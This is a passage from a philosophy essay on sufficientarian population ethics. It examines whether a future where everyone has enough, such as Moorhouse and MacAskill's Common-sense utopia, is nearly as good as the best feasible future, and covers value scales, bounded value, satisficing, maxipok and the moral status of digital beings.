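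The theory doesn't solve the problem of the person at 99 either. Bossert and colleagues rank only populations with at least one member, so they don't compare anything with an empty future. But a single person at 100 ranks above the ten billion at 10,000 and the one at 99. Adding someone at 99 always makes things worse, no matter how many people at 10,000 we add with them. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) derives a similar result, which it calls the "Snobbish Conclusion", for theories that give absolute priority to the worst-off person and have a critical level. Somebody in a large population will almost certainly fall slightly short, so a theory with lexical priority will normally face this problem.

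### Is it good to add people who have enough?

Suppose everyone already has enough, and we can create one more person at 110 without affecting anyone else. Different versions of sufficientarianism give different answers:

| View | Effect of adding a person at 110 |
|---|---|
| Only shortfalls count | None |
| Headcount | Better |
| Critical level of 100 | Better |
| Critical level of 150 | Worse |

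The last answer is hard to accept, because the new person has enough and nobody is worse off. But with a critical level of 100, ten billion people at 101 (a score of 10 billion) are a better population than a million people at 10,000 (a score of 9.9 billion). *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) notes that a result of this kind may not seem very repugnant if the critical level is high enough, but warns that a high critical level is a "double-edged sword". The higher the level is, the more good lives count against a population.

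Another option is to leave some populations unranked. In Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), *Population ethics with thresholds*, one population is better than another of a different size only if its score is higher by some margin. These margins are the "thresholds" in the title. With a critical level of 100 and a margin of 50, the scores of the two people at 200 and the five at 145 differ by only 25, so neither population is better and they are not equally good. The theory is a form of utilitarianism with no special concern for having enough. It would rank the population with three people at 10,000 and one at 99 first, with a score of 29,699.

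Sufficientarians could also use more than one threshold, a possibility Bossert and colleagues left for later work. Sakamoto took it up in a 2024 paper on multi-threshold sufficientarianism, which *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) cites. But adding thresholds doesn't by itself determine whether adding a person who is above all of them makes the outcome better.

Frankfurt's doctrine concerns what people need once they exist, so it doesn't tell us whether a future with ten billion people who have enough is better than one with ten million. A person who lacks enough has a claim to help, but someone we never create lacks nothing and has no claim on us. The doctrine may still give us a reason not to create people who wouldn't have enough.

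## How good is a future in which everyone has enough

A future in which everyone has enough could fall short of the best possible future by having too few people, and in many other ways. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the example of Common-sense utopia to ask how far short it might fall. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are "wonderfully happy". They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose between many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

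Many people would think that Common-sense utopia could hardly get much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill call one such view "easygoing liberalism". On this view, it essentially matters that people can live the lives they want, so a future basically needs only material abundance and individual freedom to be mostly great. Easygoing liberals needn't believe in a threshold for having enough, but sufficientarians have an obvious reason to reach the same conclusion, because the people in Common-sense utopia seem to be far above any plausible threshold.

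Moorhouse and MacAskill think easygoing liberalism is probably wrong, and whether they are right affects what people who care about the long run should work on. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes their essay, MacAskill (2025) gives two estimates close to his own views: humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but if it survives, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1), while making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9). But if abundance would give everyone enough, and enough was nearly as good as the best, a surviving humanity might expect to achieve 90% of the best feasible value. Removing the risk would then gain 18%, and improving the surviving futures would gain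 8%.

### Measuring a future against extinction

We need a scale to say that one future is half as good as another. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a value of 0 to extinction, in which humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor replaces it, and a value of 1 to a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5, and a near-best future, or "eutopia", has a value of at least 0.9.

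They find the value of any other future by comparing it with gambles. A future F has value p if a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction. If a 50–50 gamble between the same two outcomes would be better than a guarantee of F, then F is less than half as good as a best feasible future. These comparisons are about which prospect is better, and someone can accept them without thinking it would be right to take the gamble.

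This makes easygoing liberalism look quite plausible. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username), a summary of the essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a guarantee of Common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's intuitions strongly favour the guarantee. If those intuitions are right, Common-sense utopia has a value above 0.1, but they conclude that the intuitions are mistaken.

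OscarD, a commenter on the summary, questioned both fixed points. "Extinction" doesn't pick out a single value, because a violent extinction is worse than one that comes after a million pleasant years. MacAskill agreed that they should at least have written "near-term extinction". OscarD also asked whether some of the best 0.01% of futures are vastly better than the one at the 99.99th percentile. If so, even a future with a value of 1 could fall far short of what is possible.

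The halfway mark is also not a sufficientarian threshold. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is "nothing magical" about it, since rising from 0.1 to 0.2 is exactly as valuable as rising from 0.45 to 0.55.

### When enough is half of the best

Suppose that in some future everyone has exactly enough, with the threshold at 100 and the population fixed. Sufficientarianism's positive thesis doesn't determine how much gains above 100 are worth. Its negative thesis doesn't either, except on the zero-weight reading, which makes them worthless.

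The shift thesis is compatible with many answers to how good such a future is. If the threshold is 100, and welfare has a weight of 10 below it and 1 above it, each person at 100 scores 1,000 and each person at 1,100 scores 2,000. A future with everyone at 100 is then half as good as one with everyone at 1,100. But if everyone could be at 10,100, each would score 11,000, and a future with everyone at 100 would be only about 9% as good as the best one.

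More generally, let T be the threshold, b the level that everyone has in the best future, k the weight of a unit below the threshold, and w the weight of a unit above it. Everyone at T is at least half as good as everyone at b if

kT ≥ ½[kT + w(b − T)],

which simplifies to

b ≤ T(1 + k/w).

In other words, the gains from T to b must count for no more than the gains from 0 to T. With weights of 10 below the threshold and 1 above it, the best level can be at most 1,100. If the best level is 10,100, a unit below the threshold must count at least 100 times as much as a unit above it. The test for a near-best future is much stricter. With the same weights of 10 and 1, having everyone at 100 achieves 90% of the best only if the best level is no more than about 211.

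The result changes a lot if the weight keeps falling above the threshold. Suppose the weight is 10 up to the threshold of 100, and 100/x at each level x above it. A person at 100 then scores 1,000 and a person at 10,100 scores 1,000 + 100 × ln(101), or about 1,460, so a future with everyone at 100 achieves about 68% of the best.

| Weight of each unit | Everyone at 100, compared with everyone at 1,100 | Compared with everyone at 10,100 |
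|---|---|---|
| 1 at every level | 9% | 1% |
| 10 below the threshold, 1 above | 50% | 9% |
| 10 below the threshold, 100/x above | 81% | 68% |
| 10 below the threshold, 0 above | 100% | 100% |

On the third view, each person's score can still rise without limit, but so slowly that having everyone at 100 is at least half as good as having everyone at the best level, unless that level exceeds two million.

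The people in Common-sense utopia presumably have much more than enough, which raises its score. With a weight of 10 below the threshold of 100 and a weight of 1 above it, a person at any level x above the threshold scores 900 + x. If the best level is 10,100, everyone has to be at 4,600 or higher for the future to be at least half as good as the best. That is still demanding, since 4,600 is forty-six times the threshold.

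All these figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the scores apply to gambles as well as certain outcomes. Using them as values on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale means accepting, for example, that a guarantee of everyone at 100 is exactly as good as a one-in-eleven chance of everyone at 10,100 with extinction otherwise. Someone who agrees with the scores' ranking of certain outcomes but finds that gamble much too risky should give less weight to gains above the threshold. The second assumption is that a life at 0 is neutral. If the critical level is 100 instead, adding people at exactly 100 makes the world no better, so a future in which everyone has just enough has the same value as extinction.

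### More people with enough

So far the population has been the same in every future. If it can vary, and we add up everyone's scores, then a future with N people at level x achieves a fraction

(N/M) × g(x)/g(b)

of the value of a future with M people at level b, where g is the score of one person. A shift at the threshold changes only the second part of this formula. Suppose the best feasible future has a billion times as many people as Common-sense utopia, and people in both are at 1,100. Then Common-sense utopia achieves a billionth of the best. It would still do so if benefits above 100 had no weight at all, because each extra person with enough would still add 1,000.

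On the headcount view, therefore, a future is equally good whether people are at a level of 100 or 10,000, but a billion times better if a billion times as many people have enough.

The total-shortfall view can't be put on this scale, because it ranks an empty future as highly as any future in which everyone has enough.

If resources are fixed, giving more weight to well-being up to the threshold can make population size more important. Suppose it takes 100 units of resources to create and maintain a person, plus one more for each unit of that person's well-being. With 1,020,000 units, we could have 100 people at 10,100 or 5,100 people at 100. If each unit of well-being up to 100 has a weight of 10 and each unit above that has a weight of 1, the smaller population scores 1.1 million and the larger one 5.1 million. So a sufficientarian who adds up scores this way may think Common-sense utopia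 falls short of the best because too few people exist and those who do have far more than enough.

To avoid this, sufficientarians need to limit how much additional people can contribute, for example by capping the total. Let G be the sum of everyone's scores, and let the value of the future be G/(G + K), where K is the sum for a hundred billion people at 1,100. As G grows, the value approaches 1 but never reaches it. It is one half with those hundred billion people and almost 1 with a billion times as many. The cap on the total, rather than the threshold within each life, would then make a future like Common-sense utopia mostly great.

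Casal's requirement that there be "enough others" could play a similar role if additional people stopped adding value beyond some number. But she proposed it as part of a duty to leave enough, not as a way of judging how good the future is, and a sufficientarian would still have to explain why the benefits stop at that number.

### Why linear views are fussy

A view is easygoing if a wide range of futures are nearly as good as a best feasible one, and fussy if only a narrow range are. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider all the futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. As a rough guide, a view is fussy if, by its standards, fewer than 1% of these futures are mostly great.

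Moorhouse and MacAskill first consider views on which the most value we could achieve grows in proportion to the resources we use. The view that adds up everyone's scores, with weights of 10 and 1, is one of these at large scales, since twice the resources could support twice as many people. They say our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, so on these views even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible. Common-sense utopia, which they take to be limited to our solar system, would achieve far less.

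Besides using all the galaxies, people would have to use them in the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources are probably far better than most good ones. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and they mention a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This evidence is thin, since they admit that Russell was probably exaggerating, and the intensity of an experience isn't the same as its value. But their argument doesn't depend on it very much. Future people could do an astronomical number of things with matter and energy, and it would be surprising if most of them were nearly as good as the best.

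Whether a sufficientarian should worry about such extremes depends on how much weight they give to welfare above the threshold. Suppose some new kind of mind could have a life at 1,000,100. If each unit above 100 counts for 1, the extra million units are worth a thousand times as much as getting someone from 0 to 100. If a unit at level x counts for 100/x, the extra million are worth about 921 in total, slightly less than getting someone from 0 to 100. So a sufficientarian can deny that superb experiences matter so much. But as long as the scores of additional people add up, a future confined to one solar system will still be only a tiny fraction as good as the best one.

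### Putting a limit on value

Linear views have implications that many people find fanatical. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of Common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a natural response, holding that value has an upper limit, usually doesn't make a view easygoing.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, it makes little difference to how we should judge humanity's future. The universe may be vast or even infinite, and other civilisations probably live elsewhere in it. Suppose total goods of amount x have a value of x/(x + 1), and humanity can add at most one unit. If nobody else exists, adding half a unit achieves two thirds of the value of adding the whole unit. If other civilisations have already produced 1,000 units, adding half a unit achieves only about 50.02% of the value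 of adding the whole unit. For our purposes the view is then nearly linear, because humanity's contribution covers such a short stretch of the curve.

It seems odd that the existence of distant aliens could determine whether Common-sense utopia is mostly great. We could instead apply the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views can rank one option above another even when the lower-ranked option is at least as likely to make the universe reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to make it reach some levels.

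Even if we accept this, we have to decide how to combine good and bad things. One way is to total them separately, cap each total at 1, and subtract the bads from the goods. Suppose that a Common-sense utopia around one star gets us at least halfway to the limit on goods, and that bads count in the same way. Suppose also that our descendants settle all 10²² stars they could reach and use every star's resources well except one's, which they use for something as bad as the utopia is good. The goods are worth almost 1, but the bads take away at least 0.5, so the future is worth less than 0.5 and isn't mostly great. If bads matter more than goods, or there is no limit on how bad things can get, even fewer badly used resources would be enough to stop the future from being mostly great.

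Sufficientarians could reply that if everyone has enough, nobody's life is bad and there is nothing to subtract. This assumes that we first weigh the good and bad things within each life. A person at 500 may have had terrible headaches, which count as bads if we add up moments instead. OscarD doubts that counting goods and bads separately makes sense, because it is hard to say whether the unit should be moments, lives or galaxies. Counting by lives would help a sufficientarian, but in a civilisation of that size somebody will almost certainly fall below the threshold.

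The other way is to subtract the bads from the goods first and then apply the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this probably gives an easygoing view. Bads in one place can be offset by goods elsewhere, and once the surplus is large enough, further improvements add little. But the view has a strange implication they call scale tipping. Suppose the misery of a million galaxies exactly cancels out the happiness of many others, so that the whole future is no better than extinction. Adding one Common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the future mostly great, although almost nothing else has changed.

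OscarD proposed a version that avoids this. It multiplies people's average well-being by a number that rises more and more slowly as the population grows. Adding one happy solar system to all those galaxies barely changes the average or the population, so it barely changes the value of the future. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had originally proposed the simplest view of this kind. He said that it still has to ignore people elsewhere in the universe, makes the value of one part of the world depend on what happens in others, and probably implies that near-term extinction would be good. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses.

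The last problem arises because a limit on how good things can get makes terrible futures count for more by comparison. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the best feasible future has a value of 1 and the worst has a value of −10,000. A 1-in-10,000 chance of the worst would then make extinction better, even if we were otherwise certain to get the best. Also limiting how much bad things can count avoids this, but then in a terrible enough world it could be right to accept a vast amount of extra suffering for a small amount of extra happiness.

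A sufficientarian could hold an easygoing view, but besides setting a threshold, she would have to give little or no weight to large gains above it, put a limit on the value of additional people, and allow some shortfalls to be outweighed. Many sufficientarians would reject at least one of these conditions.

### What a sufficientarian can reject

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and lexical versions of sufficientarianism violate one of them, continuity. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a future with everyone at 10,000, B a future with the same people all at 100, and C a future with one of them at 99 and the rest at 10,000. A lexical sufficientarian who gives absolute priority to reducing the expected shortfall ranks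 A above B, but ranks any gamble with a chance of C below B. No gamble between A and C is then exactly as good as B, so this view cannot be placed on the scale.

But this doesn't show that a future with everyone at 100 is nearly as good as one with everyone at 10,000. When nobody falls short, lexical priority makes no difference. A sufficientarian who then ranks futures by total well-being, as Crisp suggests, will probably find many of these futures far worse than the best.

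The axioms also require that we can compare any two prospects, which Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise is a very substantial assumption. Someone might think that a future with a hundred billion wonderful lives is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as one with a trillion merely good lives. If they are right, there may be no fact about what fraction of the best future's value Common-sense utopia achieves.

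A better reply is that the scale measures how far a future is from the best, which doesn't show whether it is good enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that futures with a value below 0.5 could be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". MacAskill adds that the difference between today's world and Common-sense utopia might be tiny compared with the difference between that utopia and the best feasible futures. If so, ending war, poverty and disease would take us only a small part of the way up the scale, but a person's recovery from an illness would be just as valuable even if other galaxies stayed empty.

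The fraction can also change when no one's life does. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, astronomers began to realise around the 1920s that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this meant the same utopia was proportionally a billion times further from the best future than people had believed, even though it was as good as before and everyone in it would still have had enough.

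Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that Common-sense utopia seems so close to ideal partly because of a psychological bias. We often feel that our lives would be almost perfect if we had some particular thing, but once we get it, we want something else. People living in Common-sense utopia might also see much room for improvement, and they could well be right. But they can want more and still have enough.

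Some people will be unsure whether to accept an easygoing view or a fussy one. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three views, each with a probability of one third. On two of them, value has an upper limit and Common-sense utopia scores 0.8. On the third, which is linear, it scores 0.0001, so the average is about 0.53. That average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this assumption. They think the linear view should usually have more influence, because more is at stake on that view under their preferred ways of comparing the three, though they call such comparisons "very thorny". So an uncertain sufficientarian can't conclude that Common-sense utopia is probably mostly great just because she finds easygoing views more likely.

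### When one thing goes wrong

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other main argument is that a single moral mistake could destroy most of a future's value. They suggest that a future's value may be more like the product of its scores on different features, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, than their sum. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 out of 1 on six such features. The average is 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02 because of the one low score.

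In a simple version of this model, each feature gets a random score between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five features, the average future has a value of about 0.03, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures have at least half that higher value. But the model assumes much of what it is meant to illustrate. If people in a rich and well-informed society tended to get all five features right together, great futures would be much more common.

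Sufficientarians who set a separate threshold for each good should like part of this argument. Axelsen and Nielsen, for example, also deny that more of one good can always make up for too little of another. But if the goods are satiable, a future doesn't have to come close to the maximum on all of them. Six scores of 0.7 multiply to only about 0.12. If 0.7 is enough for each good and more makes no difference, each score should count as 1, which makes the product 1 too.

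Carl Shulman raised a different problem in a comment on MacAskill and finm. If a future's value depends on very many factors, we will still get most of them wrong after fixing a few, so we might multiply its value by ten and still be far from the best possible future. Shulman thinks far more is at stake in worlds where things systematically tend to go right, so it may be better to prevent a disaster in those worlds, such as a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill answered that the problem is less serious if there are only about five factors, and that we could focus on cases where society has got all but one of them right. He accepted Shulman's point about worlds where future people converge on the right values. He did not accept it about worlds where great futures are easy to reach only because value has a low limit, since less may be at stake on such views. In April 2026, the Forum invited more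 critiques of the series and announced that Moorhouse would answer questions (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*).

For a sufficientarian, some of the mistakes that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss only make a future less good than it could have been, while others mean that not everyone in it really has enough.

| Possible mistake | Does it leave anyone without enough? |
|---|---|
| Staying in one solar system | No |
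| Filling the universe with identical happy lives | No |
| Giving some people far longer and better lives than others | Not if the others' lives are good enough |
| Using up resources too quickly | Yes, if later people fall below the threshold |
| Owning digital beings and treating them badly | Yes, if they count morally |
| Making people content with very little | Yes, unless contentment is all they need |

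### Who counts as everyone

The most serious of these mistakes may concern digital beings, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think could eventually far outnumber humans. Today people own AI systems and can do what they like with them. If this continues and some of these systems have moral status, most individuals in a rich and apparently happy society could be badly off.

Suppose a hundred billion humans are at 10,100 and ten trillion digital beings are at 20. The humans all have much more than enough, but if digital beings count equally, 99% of the population is below the threshold of 100. With a weight of 10 below the threshold and 1 above it, the humans have a total score of 1.1 quadrillion and the digital beings 2 quadrillion. If the digital beings were all at 100 and the humans stayed at 10,100, the digital beings' total would be 10 quadrillion. The first future has about 28% of the value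 of the second.

This can be true even if the digital beings aren't suffering. At 20, they might mildly enjoy their lives. Common-sense utopia contains very little suffering among non-biological beings, but this doesn't guarantee that they have enough. A sufficientarian who wants to count it as a future in which everyone has enough would have to add to its description that these beings do.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention other possible wrongs. It might be wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. A theory that measures sufficiency only by well-being could miss this, but one that includes freedom among the things people need would not. It might also be bad if huge numbers of digital beings die whenever people stop running them. But if digital beings had full voting rights and multiplied quickly, they could soon control how society was run.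 Some people would consider this a great loss because they think human values are especially important. A sufficientarian would ask whether humans still had enough political freedom.

It is also unclear what would be enough for a being so unlike us. Someone might create a digital mind to do a single task and shut it down after one very happy hour. That mind would fall far short if having enough means having a good life as a whole, such as Crisp's eighty very good years, but it may have plenty if all that matters is how well things are going for it at the time.

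We could set a different threshold for each kind of being. A mouse presumably can't live as well as a flourishing human, and it seems strange to conclude that every mouse lacks enough, however well its life goes. But if thresholds differ in this way, designers of digital minds could ensure that everyone has enough by creating minds that need very little.

### Engineered to be content

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that future people might engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, so that they are highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". If having enough just means being content, then everyone in such a society would have enough.

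Sen's point that people lower their hopes to fit what they expect applies in an extreme form to people with engineered preferences. The sharecropper in Goodin's example would want higher wages if he knew about them, but these people might know exactly what they were missing and not care. Frankfurt could still ask whether it is reasonable for them to be satisfied. But if they have reflected carefully on their lives and what is important to them, they seem to meet his standard, even though somebody chose in advance what they would find important.

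People who don't measure sufficiency by contentment may also disagree about whether a life is good enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. These beings are far above any threshold if well-being consists only of pleasant experiences, but they may all be below it if well-being also requires things like knowledge and friendship. Today the main theories of well-being mostly have the same implications for how to help people, because money, health and education are useful on all of them. A society that could design minds from scratch would have to decide which theory was right.

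If it chose the wrong one, its members might never notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the wrongness of slavery, the subjugation of women and other past injustices often wasn't obvious even to the victims. The victims could at least be unhappy, though, and some rebelled. People designed to be content would have no such reason to complain, so we couldn't find out whether they had enough just by asking them.

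## Accepting a good-enough future when a better one is possible

Even if Common-sense utopia is far less valuable than the best feasible future, people might still be entitled to choose it. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this, since a moral view can assign a value to every outcome without always requiring us to bring about the best one. Satisficing means choosing an option because it is good enough, whether or not it is the best available.

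The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people decide when they can't examine every option. An employer who hires the first qualified applicant saves the time and money it would take to interview fifty more. People who want the best overall result can approve of this, because the time and money spent searching count too. Satisficing is controversial when someone knows that a better option is available with no extra sacrifice and still turns it down.

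### Slote's case for moderation

The philosopher Michael Slote defended accepting a good-enough outcome when a better one is possible in the 1980s. He pointed to fairy tales in which a hero gets a single wish and asks only for enough money to keep himself and his family comfortable for life. The hero could have wished for far more, but we don't usually think he was irrational.

Slote thinks morality allows similar moderation. In one of his cases, a poor family's car breaks down outside a resort hotel, and the manager offers them a free cabin. She picks the first empty cabin on her list that is large enough and in good repair, without checking whether there is a better one. Slote thinks she has been kind and has done nothing wrong. According to maximising consequentialism, we must always bring about the best outcome we can. This seems to imply that the manager acted wrongly, and that people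 must give up almost everything they have for strangers. A theory that accepts good-enough outcomes might be less demanding.

The hotel case is less persuasive if checking the list takes the manager no effort. Suppose she is holding the keys to two empty cabins, knows that one is much nicer, and gives the family the other. She has still helped them, but she seems to have had no reason not to give them the better one.

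### Preventing something better

Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, considers several versions of the theory and argues that all of them allow people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose any future with a value of at least 0.8 is good enough, and we are on course for a future worth 1. The simplest version allows us to deliberately reduce its value to 0.8, even if this takes effort and benefits nobody.

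Slote's examples are about people who do less good than they could, and he presumably didn't mean to defend sabotage. But if only the outcome matters, failing to improve a future is morally no different from making it worse when both lead to the same result. Slater reports in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that philosophers have widely rejected satisficing for more than twenty years because it permits people to do less good for no reason.

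A natural reply is that we may settle for less only when the better outcome would require some sacrifice from us. John Turri, in *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily*, observes that our intuitions about what morality requires become less clear when a better outcome requires an appreciable personal sacrifice, and that beyond some level of sacrifice we tend to think morality requires nothing more. This would explain why the manager needn't give up her own bed but has no excuse for handing over the worse key.

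Bradley argues that adding personal sacrifice to the theory doesn't save it. For example, a ruler might lose his palace in a future worth 1 but keep it in a future worth 0.8. Allowing the better future would be a real sacrifice for him, so the revised theory seems to let him prevent it.

Richard Yetter Chappell has proposed a limit on effort instead. According to Slater, Chappell's theory caps the willpower that a situation can require of someone, and also requires people to do at least as much good as they could with the effort they are actually making. This rules out pointless sabotage, because a saboteur could have done more good with the same effort. But some people would find it extraordinarily hard not to do something terrible. If the ruler loves his palace so much that giving it up would take more willpower than the cap allows, he may again have permission to keep everyone else out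 of the better future. It is also unclear how the theory would apply to a parliament, which has no willpower of its own.

We could forbid people to block improvements for others, but let them decline to contribute to improvements when that would require too great a sacrifice. This seems right to me as a description of what most people believe, but it makes little use of the idea that the outcome is good enough, because the sacrifice explains why people may decline and the ban on blocking improvements explains the limits of that permission.

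The threshold could still affect how large a sacrifice we can demand. If Ann is at 150, we might require her to give up 20 units to help people at 40, but only 2 to help people at 200. Sufficientarians can accept this without holding that gains above the threshold are worthless or that it is permissible to prevent them.

Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, argues that maximising and satisficing don't really conflict. Both are also compatible with scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts as better or worse without classifying any as required. On this view, a government that chose Common-sense utopia might break no obligation, even though it had more reason to choose something better.

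### Deciding for other people

Frankfurt defended people who are content with their own lives and don't look for anything better. A contented woman who turns down a promotion bears most of the loss herself, and she can usually change her mind later. Slote's hero is already in a different position, because his wish also determines what his children will have, and his being satisfied with less won't help much if one of them later needs an expensive operation.

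A decision that fixes the long-run future has far larger effects on other people. Suppose a generation at 200 permanently bans a technology that would let its descendants live at 10,000. Its members may be perfectly content, but that is no reason for their descendants to stay at 200. If the ban also changes who is born, the descendants may have no personal complaint, but the future could still be much worse than it might have been.

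A generation that pursued the best feasible future could impose its ideals on people who would have preferred a quieter life. If everyone in a future society understands the alternatives and wants to stay as they are, we have a reason to let them. But this is a reason to leave the choice to them, so it counts equally against making Common-sense utopia permanent on their behalf.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable future

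The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule, "maxipok", that looks like satisficing on the largest scale. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

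Maxipok counts every acceptable future equally, just as the headcount view counts everyone who has enough equally. If a future worth 0.5 is acceptable, maxipok favours a 91% chance of that future over a 90% chance of one worth 1, where the remaining probability in each case is extinction.

Bostrom argued that for utilitarians who want the greatest total welfare and are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so it is closer to Simon's kind of satisficing than to Slote's. We aim for an acceptable outcome because that is supposed to be the most effective way of doing good, not because we are content with an acceptable future.

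MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that following the Maxipok rule can lead to harmful choices. In their main example, new bioweapons create a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Under Maxipok, creating the government is the better choice. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument, calls this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

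To separate the two effects, let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, with the value of catastrophe set at 0. If b is the baseline and x is the action we are considering, the action's total effect is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving futures better. For the world government, the first is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the second is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so the total is −0.04. Maxipok includes only the first term, and would give the right answer here if the government made the future less than 1% worse.

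### Are acceptable futures nearly equal in value?

Maxipok therefore needs the assumption that acceptable futures differ little in value. MacAskill and Assadi call a precise version of this assumption "Dichotomy", the claim that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can lead to a future in between. Bostrom himself had written that existential risk is a less useful concept if many scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in how good they are.

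One defence of accepting a good-enough future is that good civilisations keep improving. Bostrom suggested that many of them would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track", so a future that begins at 1% of the best possible value might end up at 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind. One could argue that very rich people run out of selfish things to buy, so even a weak wish to do good would eventually direct most of their spending. But some selfish wishes, like the wish to be richer than everyone else, have no limit, and people with moral aims might use whole galaxies for mistaken ones, such as building temples to the wrong god.

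An upper limit on value could also make acceptable futures nearly equal in value. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but high enough that we aren't already close to it, since otherwise survival would add little. Even then, some terrible futures could be far worse than others. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and find it fairly plausible that a version with ten times as many victims would be ten times as bad. Making a terrible future less terrible might then be the most valuable thing we could do, but following maxipok would mean ignoring this.

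The third defence is that the best possible use of resources is so much better than any other that every other future is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They ask readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with neutral experiences otherwise. Most of us would probably take the guarantee, which suggests we don't think the best possible experiences are a thousand times better than our own best ones. They admit we may lack imagination. But if several groups divide up space and only some of them use it in the best way, the future could have almost any fraction of the best possible value.

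This last reply seems the strongest, because it works even if the best uses are extraordinary. But it requires such divisions to last. MacAskill and Assadi think the divisions could last, since advanced AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely, and groups that settled distant stars might be able to defend them against much richer attackers.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Against Maxipok* replied that most permanent changes of this kind would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could have had. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would mean preventing them. The commenter accepted that an even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a useless one would be an exception.

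This makes maxipok more defensible, but it also makes the threshold for an "OK" outcome depend on how good things could have been. A future can therefore fall below the threshold even if nobody in it lacks anything. If losing 90% of the possible value is a catastrophe, then on a linear view a permanent Common-sense utopia is a catastrophe, even though everyone in it is wonderfully happy.

### A safe option and an ambitious one

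Moorhouse and MacAskill construct a choice in which it matters a great deal how close Common-sense utopia is to the best:

| | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose dystopia is the worst feasible future and has a value of −1, with the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0 as before. If Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the expected value of the safe option is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, and that of the ambitious option is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.60. If Common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001, as it might be on a linear view, the safe option's expected value falls to about 0.05, while the ambitious option's stays at 0.60. The two options are equally good when Common-sense utopia is worth about 0.61.

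Maxipok's recommendation also depends on whether Common-sense utopia counts as acceptable. If it does, the safe option has a 95% chance of an acceptable future, compared with 70% for the ambitious one. If it counts as a catastrophe because so much potential is wasted, the safe option's chance falls to 5%.

A sufficientarian who gives shortfalls lexical priority would choose the safe option on either valuation, as long as everyone has enough in Common-sense utopia and many people in the dystopia do not. One who only gives shortfalls extra weight would still need to know how much the gains above the threshold are worth.

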